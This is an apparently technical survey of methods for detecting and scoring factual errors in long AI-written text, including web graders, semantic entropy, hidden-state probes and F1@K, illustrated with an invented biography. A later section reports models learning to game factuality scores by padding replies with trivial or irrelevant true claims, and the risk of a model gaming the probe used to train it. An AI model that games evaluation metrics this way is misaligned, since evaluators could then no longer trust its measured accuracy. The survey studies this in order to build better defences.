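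Saeed and Razniewski counted contradicted and unverifiable claims separately. For the subjects in their random sample that had a Wikipedia page, 68.4% of GPT-5 mini's claims were supported, 1.2% were contradicted and 30.5% were unverifiable. A two-way verdict would have combined the last two into an unsupported rate of nearly 32%. The unverifiable share also rose as the model moved away from its starting subject, the engineer Vannevar Bush, from 4% for subjects one link away to 43% for subjects six links away. The contradicted share never rose above 2%.

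They conclude that the supported rate is low because the source has poor coverage, not because the model hallucinates, but the evidence doesn't establish this. The less a source contains about a subject, the less likely it is to contradict a made-up claim about it. We would expect a low contradicted rate on obscure subjects if the model knew them well, but also if it made up things that nobody had written about.

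### An "undecidable" verdict

People can sometimes settle claims that a grader can't, which gives a rough idea of how many of those claims are true. *FactBench* (Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces VERIFY, a grader that labels claims supported, unsupported or undecidable. It searches in five rounds, using the results of each to write a better query for the next. It then summarises the relevant evidence and compares it with the claim before choosing a label.

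Two annotators checked 570 claims that VERIFY had labeled undecidable and found that 57% were factual. The share was 68% for claims from GPT-4o and 51% for those from Llama 3.1 405B. Counting every undecidable claim as an error would be wrong more often than right, and would overstate GPT-4o's errors in particular. Based on this check, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues count an undecidable claim as half an error when they measure the severity of hallucination in a reply.

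However, the label conflates opinions with claims that lack evidence. Llama 3.1 405B had the largest share of undecidable claims, mainly because it used words such as "solid" and "well-known" more often. Whether something is "solid" in this way is a matter of opinion that searching can't settle.

VERIFY also outperformed three other graders by an average of 15.7% when accuracy on factual claims and accuracy on the rest counted equally. One of the three, FactCheck-GPT, judged the largest share of all claims correctly. It relied on its model's internal knowledge when a search failed, which made it lenient, and lenient grading raises that share when most claims are true. All the graders judged claims extracted by VERIFY's own method, which may have given VERIFY some advantage.

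### Fewer searches and longer documents

*FaStfact* is designed to search only for claims that need it. The model that extracts the claims also labels each one from memory, with options such as "supported", "likely supported" and "unsure". The tool accepts a label without searching only if the label is definite and the model gave it a high enough probability. For all other claims, it downloads the full pages behind the search results, cuts them into chunks, and gives the grader the chunks whose wording best matches the claim. The grader then assigns one of five labels, including separate ones for conflicting evidence and not enough evidence.

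Wan and colleagues compared five graders, all using the same underlying model, with human annotations of 400 replies. Under the human verdicts, the replies scored an average of 0.792 out of 1 on a measure that combines accuracy with the number of claims.

| Grader | Average score | Tokens per reply |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 0.792 | – |
| *FaStfact* | 0.780 | 5,615 |
| *VERISCORE* | 0.899 | 22,848 |
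| ExpertQA | 0.919 | 7,893 |
| SAFE | 0.960 | 49,622 |
| FacTool | 0.987 | 4,480 |

Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model processes, so their number is a rough measure of cost. *FaStfact* came much closer to the human score than the others, and only FacTool used fewer tokens.

The close match is partly due to errors that cancel out. On biographies, *FaStfact*'s average score was 0.677, far above the human average of 0.522. On a set of essays, advice and open questions, its average was 0.774, below the human average of 0.889. An evaluator who used it only on biographies would therefore get much less accurate scores than the overall average suggests. Skipping searches also brings back some of the risk that searching was meant to remove, because a model can assign high confidence to a common misconception.

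### Judging every claim in one pass

In *VERIFASTSCORE*, Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025) wanted a grader fast enough to use during training, when a model may produce many thousands of replies. They calculated that for a typical reply of 14 sentences, *VERISCORE* needs 14 model calls to extract 23 claims, then 23 searches and 23 more model calls to judge them. These 60 or so operations take about 100 seconds.

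Rajendhran and colleagues' faster version searches for evidence on each sentence instead of each claim and puts all the snippets, about 186, into a single prompt with the reply. A small model then lists the claims and their verdicts in one pass. They report that this version is 6.6 times as fast, but the average times they give, about 104 seconds for the slower version and 23 for the faster, differ by a factor of about 4.5. The 6.6 may be an average of the ratios for individual replies.

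The fast version ranks models much as the slow one does, with a correlation of 0.94 across 12 models. The correlation falls to 0.80 for individual replies, and agreement is weaker still on individual claims. The fast version found the same claim and gave the same verdict 66% of the time, gave a different verdict 18% of the time, and missed the claim 15% of the time. That is good enough for comparing models on many prompts, but not for identifying which sentence of a biography is wrong. The small model also learned from *VERISCORE*'s verdicts, so it has probably picked up some of the same mistakes, including any tendency to reject true claims for lack of evidence.

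### Searches that others can repeat

*FactSearch* replaces Google with SearXNG, a free program that an evaluator can run on their own computer. SearXNG sends each query to Brave, Qwant, DuckDuckGo, Mojeek and Startpage and combines the results. The evaluator chooses which search engines to use and pays nothing per search.

On a set of 50 questions and answers, *FactSearch*, which uses open search, judged 91% of claims correctly using GPT-4, compared with 84% for FacTool, which uses Google. The test is small, and Fang and Mackenzie took FacTool's results from a 2023 paper, so the two tools searched the web years apart. Even so, open search seems good enough to replace a commercial service.

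The evidence for repeatability is weaker, because Fang and Mackenzie compared accuracy and didn't test whether repeated runs gave the same verdicts. They acknowledge that results will change as the web changes. Running the search program locally keeps the settings constant but not the pages, so an evaluator who needs identical evidence next year still has to save it.

### Sources that conflict, change or come from AI

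Graders handle conflicting sources differently. *FactSearch* marks a claim as not factual when sources disagree. Fang and Mackenzie defend this as the safer mistake because a person can then investigate. *OpenFC* (2026) has a separate verdict for when credible sources disagree about the core of a claim. In the Brandvik example, a reader would know from that verdict that someone has to choose between the newspaper and the journal on claim 8, whereas claim 9 needs more searching.

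Counting sources doesn't resolve a conflict between them, because many web pages copy each other. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) instructs its grader not to let repeated or copied passages outvote a conflicting one. If ten websites had copied the 1958 newspaper report, they would add nothing to the case for claim 8. *CoVer* (2026) rechecks evidence that appears to support a claim and rejects any that only quotes a rumour or concerns a different person or time. It then labels the claim "refuted". That label is too strong, because a rumour that fails to support a claim isn't evidence against it.

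A source can also be wrong. PerplexityAI's claim about Sajid Nadiadwala's awards repeated a mistaken sentence in Wikipedia, and the news article that Wikipedia cited didn't support it. A grader that read only the Wikipedia sentence would have marked the claim as supported.

Other conflicts come from the passage of time. A town's population in 2020 doesn't refute a claim about its population in 2026, and *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* instructs its grader accordingly. *OpenFC* gives its grader a cut-off date for the evidence on each claim, so a model doesn't lose credit over events that happened after it wrote the text. An evaluator checking whether an old article is still accurate would need current evidence, though.

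Graders now also risk checking one model's claims against text written by another. Grokipedia, xAI's AI-written encyclopedia, is an obvious source of such text. Saeed and Razniewski compared its articles with ones GPT-5 mini wrote from memory about the same 1,000 subjects, all of which have heavily edited Wikipedia pages. Wikipedia supported 79.1% of Grokipedia's claims and contradicted 1.8%, compared with 86.0% and 0.8% for GPT-5 mini's. Yet Grokipedia's wording was about twice as similar to Wikipedia's as GPT-5 mini's was, and Saeed and Razniewski suspect that much of Grokipedia is rewritten from retrieved text.

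If a search returns both Wikipedia and a rewritten version of it, the grader may count one source as two. A false claim made up by one model could also reach the web and later appear as evidence for the same claim in another model's text. How often either happens is unclear, but open web search does not protect against either problem. Saeed and Razniewski get some protection from a list of 133 approved websites and from blocking Wikipedia's mirrors in their web search. The list also reduces coverage. Of the 433 subjects in their random sample that had no Wikipedia page, 122 also had no usable evidence on the approved sites.

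## Estimating error from the model alone

Checking a reply against the web takes time and money, and some subjects have no usable page. Obeso and colleagues spent about $0.70 and 45 seconds on each reply they had checked this way. That is acceptable for building a dataset but not for a chatbot that has to respond at once, since a warning is of little use after the reader has finished the reply.

Without outside evidence, an evaluator can learn something from the model itself. The evaluator can request the same text several times and compare the results, look at the probability the model gave each word, ask the model whether a claim is true, or examine the model's internal calculations as it writes. Anyone who can use a model can ask it questions, but word probabilities are available only if the developer discloses them, and examining internal calculations requires a copy of the model.

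### Asking for the same text again

*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) uses disagreement between a model's repeated attempts as a sign of error. In the paper's example, a model is likely to give "footballer" a high probability after "Lionel Messi is a". After "John Smith is a", it has to spread the probability over many professions, so repeated attempts will produce different ones.

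SelfCheckGPT used GPT-3 to write Wikipedia-style passages on 238 subjects, mostly people, and then 20 more passages on each subject with more randomness in the choice of words. In the most accurate version of the method, ChatGPT judged whether each of the 20 passages supported each sentence of the first. A sentence's score is the share of passages that don't support it, so a sentence that 15 of the 20 fail to support scores 0.75.

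Annotators found mistakes in 73% of the original sentences. With 20 extra passages from the model, the scores, averaged over each passage, had a correlation of 0.78 with the annotators' ratings, compared with 0.58 for the best measure based on GPT-3's word probabilities. With only four extra passages, the correlation was slightly lower, at 0.76. The correlation was 0.86 when ChatGPT compared the sentences with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article instead of the extra passages.

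GPT-3's errors were also easy to detect, because it had made up many of the passages entirely. It is harder to catch a wrong date from a model that gets most things right.

### Grouping answers by meaning

"Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" are worded differently but give the same answer. A method that counts them as disagreement will report uncertainty where there is none. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) therefore group the answers by meaning before measuring how much they vary. Two answers belong in the same group if each entails the other, meaning that neither could be true without the other. A language model, or a smaller program trained for the purpose, judges entailment.

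The evaluator then calculates the entropy of the groups, which measures how spread out the answers are:

H = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

Here p(c) is the share of answers in group c, and the sum runs over all the groups. Suppose someone asks a model ten times when Ottilie Brandvik was born, and the answers fall into four groups:

| Answer | Times given | p | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1921 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.367 |
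| 1919 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.361 |
| 1923 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.322 |
| 1918 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.230 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 1.280 |

The entropy is about 1.28 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. Ten different answers would give 2.30, the maximum for ten attempts, and ten identical answers would give 0.

Semantic entropy detects uncertainty, so it can miss errors that a model repeats consistently and flag answers that are correct. According to the invented birth register, Brandvik was born in 1919. If the model had answered 1921 all ten times, the entropy would be 0, the same as for ten correct answers. The score of 1.28 also applies to the question rather than to any one answer, so a biography that correctly says 1919 gets the same score as one that says 1921.

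Farquhar and colleagues set out to detect confabulations, which they define as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, a model asked about the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes correctly names the protein variant KRAS G12C and sometimes wrongly names KRAS G12D. Farquhar and colleagues explicitly exclude mistakes that a model makes consistently because its training data was wrong.

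The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) is the probability that a method scores a randomly chosen error as more suspect than a randomly chosen correct answer. Guessing gives 0.5, and a method that ranks every error above every correct answer gives 1. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets with short answers, semantic entropy had an average AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy calculated without grouping answers by meaning.

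The grouping can go wrong too. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model sometimes answered 1998 and sometimes 1 October 1998. The program put these answers in separate groups, so the method wrongly flagged the answer.

### Adapting the method to long text

A biography answers many questions, so regenerating it sentence by sentence doesn't work well for estimating error. One attempt may describe the subject's family and the next the subject's career, in which case the sentences differ even if the model's uncertainty about every fact in them is low.

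Farquhar and colleagues instead split the text into claims and have a model write questions that each claim would answer. From "The Skarn Bridge opened in 1958", it might produce "When did the Skarn Bridge open?" The original model answers each question three times without seeing the original text. The evaluator groups the answers and the original claim by meaning, calculates the entropy, and averages it across the claim's questions. On 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 lesser-known people, this method found false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. The sample was small and came from only one model.

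*IUQ* (2026) also questions a model about each claim separately and gives another reason to do so. It reports that models sometimes make up facts to keep a long text logically consistent. If so, a false detail may fit its surroundings well, and a question asked outside that context is more likely to expose it. The finding is a little surprising because GPT-4o made no more errors than usual after researchers altered facts in the opening of a biography. However, that experiment counted errors in the rest of the text and didn't examine why the model made them.

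### A comparison on long replies

Bouchard and colleagues compared these approaches on the same replies. Five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick, each wrote 500 biographies and answered 400 requests for facts about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. Each model also produced ten more replies to every prompt. A grader labelled the claims by comparing them with Wikipedia.

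The simplest method estimates the probability that each of the ten other replies entails a given claim in the original reply. The claim's score is the average of those ten probabilities. If four replies gave Brandvik's birth year as 1921 and three gave 1919, a claim of 1921 would score about 0.4 and a claim of 1919 about 0.3, so the scores would at least distinguish the two claims.

A more elaborate method collects the claims from all the replies, builds a network linking each claim to the replies that contain it, and scores each claim by how central it is. The study also tested a method that asks questions about each claim, similar to that of Farquhar and colleagues, and one that asks models to state their confidence. The table gives the range of AUCs across the five models for the best version of each method.

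| Method | Biographies | Science and geography |
|---|---|---|
| Compare claim with ten other replies | 0.72–0.79 | 0.67–0.72 |
| Network of claims and replies | 0.73–0.80 | 0.66–0.72 |
| Ask for the model's confidence | 0.59–0.69 | 0.58–0.65 |
| Turn claim into a question | 0.62–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |

The network method was slightly ahead on biographies, but simple comparison was never more than 0.01 behind the best method and needed about a third as many extra calls to a model. Questioning did badly and needed by far the most extra calls, roughly 175 for a reply with 25 claims, against 11 for simple comparison.

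The poor result for questioning doesn't necessarily contradict Farquhar and colleagues, who used larger claims. Very small claims, such as those about Katherine Ryan's professions, are hard to turn into good questions.

Bouchard and colleagues also tried a version of simple comparison that penalised a claim only if another reply contradicted it. It did worse for every model on both sets of prompts, with AUCs of 0.63 to 0.73 on biographies. Evidently, it is informative when a model leaves a claim out of its other replies, even if nothing in them contradicts it. But penalising omissions also makes a true but minor detail look suspicious if the model happens to mention it only once.

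When the team removed the lower-scoring half of the claims from Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, the share of correct claims rose from 72% to about 90%. Using five extra replies worked almost as well as using ten. But most of the scores were poor estimates of probability, so a claim that scores 0.8 does not necessarily have an 80% chance of being true. Removing doubtful claims can also make a text look more reliable than it is, since readers no longer see where the model was unsure. The team's software therefore keeps the original reply and all the scores.

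Some of the gap between an AUC of 0.79 and a perfect 1 may come from the labels, because a true claim that the model repeats every time counts as an error if Wikipedia doesn't support it. The rest presumably includes false claims that the models repeated consistently.

### Word probabilities and self-assessment

Generating ten extra replies takes a lot of computation, whereas a model calculates word probabilities anyway. To test how well these probabilities reveal specific errors, Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, created HalluEntity, a set of 157 biographies written by ChatGPT. They started from existing verdicts on atomic facts and traced each one back to the words responsible. For example, one sentence said that someone was born on March 9, 1941, in Ramos Mejia. The date was right but the place was wrong, so only "Ramos Mejia"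 was labelled an error. GPT-4o labelled the text first, and the researchers corrected its labels.

The result was 18,785 labelled units, 15% of them wrong. "Entity" is a loose term here and includes phrases such as "strategic thinking". Errors were more common towards the end of a sentence, affecting 36% of the last six words compared with 9% of the first six. Sentences in biographies often start with the subject's name or a pronoun, which the model is unlikely to get wrong, and the new information comes later.

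Yeh and colleagues got an AUC of only 0.57 using probabilities from Llama 3 8B, a small open model. The best of their five methods reached 0.78 by focusing on keywords and accounting for uncertainty about earlier words. Even at its best setting, this method missed a third of the errors, and only 38% of the units it flagged were wrong.

Raw probabilities are a noisy signal because a word can have a low probability either when the model is uncertain about the fact or when there were many good ways to phrase the sentence. The test was also harder than necessary, because ChatGPT had written the biographies and a different model supplied the probabilities. Manakul and colleagues had already found that substitute models did noticeably worse than the model that wrote the text. When Obeso and colleagues used the writing model's own probabilities, AUCs on long replies were between 0.64 and 0.76.

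Asking the model directly is even simpler, but it works poorly on long text. Obeso and colleagues showed two Llama models sentences from their own replies and asked whether each contained a hallucination. The AUC was 0.81 to 0.89 for answers to trivia questions but only 0.58 to 0.68 for long replies. Training the models for this task barely helped. The larger model did better than the smaller one, so today's leading models may be better at detecting their own errors, but Obeso and colleagues didn't test that.

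### Marking entities while the model writes

Obeso and colleagues wanted to flag errors as they appeared on the screen, and claims are badly suited to this. For example, Brandvik's biography says that she graduated in 1946 and joined her firm "the same year". An extractor has to combine the two parts to get the claim that she joined in 1946, and by then the model has finished the sentence. But an entity such as "Bergen" starts and ends at definite tokens, so a program can score it immediately.

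To get examples of right and wrong entities, the team first collected long replies from several models. Claude Sonnet 4 then searched the web for each name, date, number and citation and labelled it "supported", "not supported" or "insufficient information". The team treated the last two labels as errors and gave every token in an entity that entity's label.

They then trained a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal calculations as its input. For every token, each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. The probe uses the hidden state from a layer about 95% of the way through the model and turns it into a probability that the token belongs to a wrong entity:

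p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

In this formula, h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The product w·h multiplies each number in h by its matching weight and adds the results. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts any number z into a value between 0 and 1, so 0 becomes 0.5 and 2 becomes about 0.88. Training finds the w and b that best fit the labels. The model already calculates h, so the probe adds almost no delay.

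A labelled entity is often longer than the actual mistake. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the final token, "02", is wrong, but all four tokens carry the error label. Suppose the probe gives "born" and "in" a 0.05 probability of error each, "20" a probability of 0.1, and "02" a probability of 0.9. Those scores are sensible, but the standard training penalty for them is high. For a token with the error label, the penalty is usually −ln p, which is 3.0 for each of the first two tokens, 2.3 for the third and 0.1 for the last, a total of about 8.4.

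The team therefore added a second penalty that considers only the highest score in each entity:

Loss = (1 − ω) × (sum of token penalties) + ω × (sum of penalties on each entity's highest score)

In the second part of the loss, the penalty for "born in 2002" is only 0.1, because one token scores 0.9. If the date were correct, the same score would bring a penalty of 2.3, so the probe has to give every token in a correct entity a low score. The weight ω rises from 0 to 1 during training, so the probe is trained on every token early on and can later give high scores only to the tokens that best reveal the error. In the first part of the loss, tokens inside entities also count ten times as much as other tokens, because ordinary words are much more numerous and would otherwise dominate it.

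A second version of the probe adds adapters, small sets of trainable weights inside the language model. These improve detection but also change what the model writes. In a test on Llama 3.1 8B, a judge preferred the altered model's replies to the original's 36% of the time. Adding a penalty for departing from the original model's word probabilities raised that share to 53%, while the AUC stayed at about 0.89.

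### How well the probes work

These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B on LongFact and two other sets of prompts. HealthBench contains medical questions that the probes were not trained on, and TriviaQA contains questions with short answers. The second column shows how many wrong entities each method caught when its threshold was set so that it also wrongly flagged 10% of the correct ones.

| Method | LongFact AUC | LongFact errors caught | HealthBench AUC | TriviaQA AUC |
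|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of next word | 0.71 | 30% | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 39% | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 65% | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Probe with adapters | 0.90 | 72% | 0.91 | 0.98 |

The probes' lead is large and held up on medical questions, but the comparison somewhat favoured the probes. To score an entity with semantic entropy, the team cut the reply off just before the entity, had the model continue ten times, and grouped the continuations. After "Ottilie Brandvik was born in", one continuation might be "Bergen" and another "1921". Both could be true, but they would fall into different groups and raise the entropy. Farquhar and colleagues used questions because of a larger version of this problem. The probes also learned from the same annotator that labelled the test replies, so they could pick up its tendencies, whereas semantic entropy doesn't learn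 from labels.

Even the best probe would raise many false alarms. Suppose a text contains 100 entities and 15 are wrong. A probe that catches 72% of the errors and wrongly flags 10% of the correct entities would flag about 11 wrong entities and 8 or 9 correct ones, so over 40% of its flags would be false alarms.

The team also used a probe to make Llama 3.3 70B abstain from SimpleQA questions when any token scored above 0.5. Accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 28% to 50%, but the share it answered fell from 76% to 19%. Correct answers therefore fell from about 21% of all questions to under 10%.

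A probe can run on a different model from the one that wrote the text. When Obeso and colleagues fed one model's replies into another, the AUCs were usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of those for the writing model's own probe. An evaluator could therefore check text from a closed model with a probe on an open one, although replies from larger models were harder to check. The result suggests that the probes rely mostly on general signs of error rather than on the writing model's uncertainty.

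### Probes on a newer model

*Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) replaces the linear formula with a small neural network and reports better detection of wrong entities. Prasad, Watts and colleagues at the company Goodfire ran a more demanding test in *Features as Rewards* (2026), using probes on Google's open model Gemma 3 12B. One probe finds the entities in a reply and another estimates whether each is wrong.

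On held-out examples, the second probe had an AUC of 0.94. In use, between 85% and 88% of its warnings were right, but it caught only 56% to 61% of the errors. Part of the reason is that Gemini 2.5 Pro had already marked the entities in the held-out examples, whereas in use the first probe had to find them. The researchers had also trained Gemma further by then, so its internal calculations had shifted. A high AUC in a paper may therefore overstate how many errors readers would be warned about.

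The further training used additional probes as a source of rewards. When a probe flagged an entity, Gemma had to keep, withdraw or correct it, and other probes scored the withdrawals and corrections. The training and the corrections together reduced errors by 58%, as judged by Gemini with web search. Most of the reduction (35 percentage points) came from inserting corrections into the text, after which Gemma made fewer errors in the rest of the text. Using probes for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini.

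A model trained against a probe could learn to produce text that scores well on the probe without being more accurate. Prasad and colleagues tried to prevent this by calculating the rewards on an unchanged copy of Gemma, and the improvement in Gemini's ratings suggests that this worked. They warn that longer training might change the result. Either way, evaluators should avoid scoring a model with the probe used to train it.

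### Errors these methods miss

Misconceptions that a model repeats consistently are the hardest errors to find from the model alone. *SAC3* (2023) tries to expose them by rephrasing the question and asking other models. This helps if a different wording or model produces a different answer. It helps less if the mistake is common on the web, since several models may have learned it from similar data.

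Probes learn from labels based on outside evidence, not from disagreement between answers, so they might detect some errors that a model would repeat every time. But if a model learned a falsehood the same way it learned true facts, its hidden states may contain nothing to distinguish them. Obeso and colleagues don't report results for such errors separately. Their probes also inherit the annotator's mistakes, including any true but obscure facts that it labelled as errors because it couldn't confirm them.

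Entity probes can also miss errors that don't involve a wrong entity. For example, the biography could give the wrong reason for Brandvik leaving Lunde & Falk but still have the right person, firm and year. In such cases the annotator sometimes labelled a whole phrase, like one that blamed a named senator for the failure of a treaty. The probes can learn from those examples, but most labelled spans were short, with a median of five tokens.

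For these reasons, the methods are more useful for deciding which claims to check than for giving final verdicts. Prasad and colleagues suggest using a more expensive checker whenever a probe is unsure, much as *FaStfact* does with web searches. An evaluator can estimate how many confident misconceptions the method misses by also running searches on a random sample of the claims the model seemed sure about.

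## Turning verdicts into a score

The grader found seven of the 12 claims in Ottilie Brandvik's biography supported, two contradicted and three inconclusive. To compare this text with others, an evaluator has to turn those verdicts into a number. The biography can score 78%, score 58% or fail outright, depending on the formula.

### Scores for one text

Most studies use factual precision, the share of a text's claims that are supported. The alternatives differ mainly in how they treat inconclusive claims.

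| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Factual precision | 7 / 12 | 58.3% |
| Error rate, counting inconclusive claims as errors | (2 + 3) / 12 | 41.7% |
| Error rate, counting inconclusive claims as half an error | (2 + 1.5) / 12 | 29.2% |
| Error rate, counting only contradicted claims | 2 / 12 | 16.7% |
| Precision among settled claims | 7 / (7 + 2) | 77.8% |
| All-or-nothing rule | At least one error | Fail |

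The 41.7% error rate counts the storm of 1961, which no source mentions, as an error just like the medal that Brandvik certainly didn't win. The 16.7% rate avoids that, but it treats every inconclusive claim as if it were correct. Precision among settled claims leaves out the inconclusive ones, which is risky for obscure subjects. A text with one supported claim and 11 inconclusive ones would score 100%.

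To score a model, evaluators usually score each text and average the results. This gives a short text as much influence as a long one. If a model writes Brandvik's biography and another text with four claims, all supported, its average precision is 79.2%. If the claims are pooled instead, 11 of 16 are supported, or 68.8%.

The all-or-nothing rule gets harsher as texts get longer. If every claim independently had a 95% chance of being right, a text of 12 claims would pass 54% of the time and a text of 60 claims only 5% of the time. The rule is therefore a poor way to compare long biographies, but it can work well in training. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) gave a model a reward of 1 if a grader found no contradiction between its reply and a set of web pages, and 0 otherwise. They argue that partial credit lets a model raise its reward by changing its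 style. On a 4-billion-parameter model, their method cut the share of unsupported claims in long replies by 43%, versus 29% with *VERISCORE* as the reward.

A reply with no claims also earns the full reward under this rule. Chen, Asai and colleagues therefore penalised the model for moving too far from its original word probabilities. They report that the trained models made nearly as many correct claims as before training.

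### Combining precision with quantity

Factual precision takes no account of how much information a text contains, so a model can score 100% by writing one safe sentence. F1@K, which Song and colleagues adopted from SAFE, also counts supported claims, up to a target number K. For a text with C claims, of which S are supported:

P = S / C

R = min(S / K, 1)

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R), or 0 if S = 0

P is precision, and R is a rough stand-in for recall, the share of relevant facts that a text includes. F1 is their harmonic mean, an average that stays closer to the lower of the two. With K = 10, Brandvik's biography has P = 0.583 and R = 0.7, so its F1 is 0.636. When S is no larger than K, F1 simplifies to 2S / (C + K), which is 14 / 22 here.

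The *VERISCORE* paper describes S as the number of supported claims, but its printed formula for S also divides by C, which is evidently a slip. Precision then divides by C again, so following the formulas literally would give the biography a score of 0.053.

Suppose a more cautious model writes only four claims about Brandvik, all supported. Its precision is perfect, but R is 0.4 and F1@10 is 0.571. The biography with a wrong birth year and an invented medal therefore scores higher than the one with no errors. Some readers would agree with that ranking because the longer text gives them more information, but someone copying facts into a reference book probably wouldn't.

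### Raising a score without improving the text

These scores depend on counting claims, and an extractor can change the count by splitting claims more finely. The biography's third claim, that Brandvik graduated from the technical university in Trondheim in 1946, could become four:

- Brandvik graduated.
- Brandvik graduated from a university.
- Brandvik graduated from the technical university in Trondheim.
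- Brandvik graduated from the technical university in Trondheim in 1946.

The biography now has 10 supported claims out of 15, although its wording hasn't changed. A model can get the same improvement by adding three statements nobody would dispute, for example that Brandvik was a person, that the Skarn Bridge is a bridge and that Bergen is in Norway.

| Version | Supported claims | All claims | Precision | F1@10 |
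|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original biography | 7 | 12 | 58.3% | 0.636 |
| Four safe claims only | 4 | 4 | 100% | 0.571 |
| One supported claim split into four | 10 | 15 | 66.7% | 0.800 |
| Three trivial claims added | 10 | 15 | 66.7% | 0.800 |

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Core*, trained models to exploit this weakness. Ordinary biographies from Mistral-7B scored 54.0% on Min and colleagues' measure. The model scored 83.0% after training to write obvious statements and 78.0% after training to repeat easy facts. Even GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, reached 82.2% by writing obvious statements.

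They fix this with a filter that selects claims before the grader judges them. It never keeps two claims if one entails the other, and it gives more weight to claims that are hard to guess from truisms such as "X is a person". Of the four claims about Brandvik's degree, it should keep only the last. The filter lowered the score for obvious statements from 83.0% to 36.2% and GPT-2's score from 82.2% to 0.7%. Scores for ordinary biographies fell by only about four points.

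Models can also develop this kind of behaviour without anyone intending it. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with several rewards and used GPT-4o to compare its replies with the original model's. The table gives averages over six sets of prompts.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per reply | Comparisons won |
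|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and number of supported claims | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and a judge's preference | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

The model with the best precision and the most supported claims wrote the least helpful replies. True but general statements that had little to do with the question had inflated both numbers. When asked who Leon Wildes was, a model in an early experiment replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Those facts are neither trivial nor repetitive, so catching them requires a separate relevance check, which the *Core* filter can include.

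### What the target number assumes

F1@K treats K supported claims as a complete answer. For each kind of text, Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims in replies from all the models they tested. K was 11 for prompts from shared ChatGPT conversations, 26 for biographies and 32 for LongFact. With K = 26, Brandvik's biography would score 0.368 instead of 0.636.

A median taken from the models under test depends on which models are included. Adding several long-winded models would raise K and lower the scores of other models whose responses had not changed. The median also includes unsupported claims, so models that make things up can raise the target for every model.

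Song and colleagues acknowledge that the score favours longer replies. The June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 averaged 56.0 over six kinds of text, and the November version averaged 43.5. Song and colleagues attribute the drop to the length of the replies, which fell from about 16 sentences to about nine.

Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, object that the number of facts a good answer needs can't be inferred from model behaviour, because it depends on the question and on how much detail the user wants. With K = 20, a complete answer to a simple question might need only five claims and so get R = 0.25, while an answer to a complex question could get R = 1 with a third of the important facts missing. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues call K "semi-arbitrary" and instead report the number of supported claims alongside precision.

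### Comparing a text with a list of facts

Another way to measure recall is to list facts that a good answer might include and count how many the text covers. Liu and colleagues did this in *VERIFACT* for 1,096 real questions, a collection they call FactRBench. For 649 prompts from chatbot conversations, they had four leading models write answers and kept the claims that web evidence supported. For the other 447, from Reddit forums on subjects such as science and history, they extracted the facts from popular human answers.

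One question was why English is not the official language of the United States. A Llama model replied that the country had no official language at the federal level, although English was the most widely spoken. Every claim was supported, but the reply gave no reason and covered only 34% of the reference facts.

Across 12 models, GPT-4o had both the highest precision (83.3%) and the highest recall (52.4%), but the order of the other models sometimes depended on the measure. Qwen2.5-32B had 82.8% precision and 44.1% recall, while Llama 3.1 405B had 76.5% and 46.1%. Their F1 scores were almost identical, at 57.52 and 57.54, so F1 alone doesn't show that Qwen made fewer errors and Llama covered more.

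Recall also depends heavily on who wrote the reference answers. GPT-4o covered 77.1% of the reference facts for the chatbot prompts but only 16.5% for the Reddit questions. It had helped write the chatbot list, which probably inflated the first figure. But Mistral-123B hadn't helped, and its recall fell almost as far, from 67.3% to 16.6%. Liu and colleagues think this is because people's answers vary more than models' do. A recall of 17% therefore doesn't show that a reply is bad, since no single reply is likely to mention everything several people thought of.

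This approach is hard to apply to the most open-ended requests. Liu and colleagues removed questions such as which ten restaurants in Tokyo are best, because nobody could list all the facts that a good answer might contain. A biography is easier, but an evaluator still has to decide whether Brandvik's hobbies belong on the list.

Jafari and colleagues deal with this by weighting the facts. A model rates each one from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and for how central it is to the subject. They rescale the ratings to run from 0 to 1 and combine them into an importance score. Weighted recall is the total importance of the facts that the text covers, divided by the total for the whole list. Suppose a list for Brandvik has four facts:

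| Reference fact | Importance | In the biography? |
|---|---|---|
| She designed the Skarn Bridge | 1.00 | Yes |
| She worked for Lunde & Falk | 0.75 | Yes |
| She later taught engineering | 0.75 | No |
| She kept bees | 0.25 | No |

Plain recall is 50%, and weighted recall is 1.75 / 2.75, or 63.6%.

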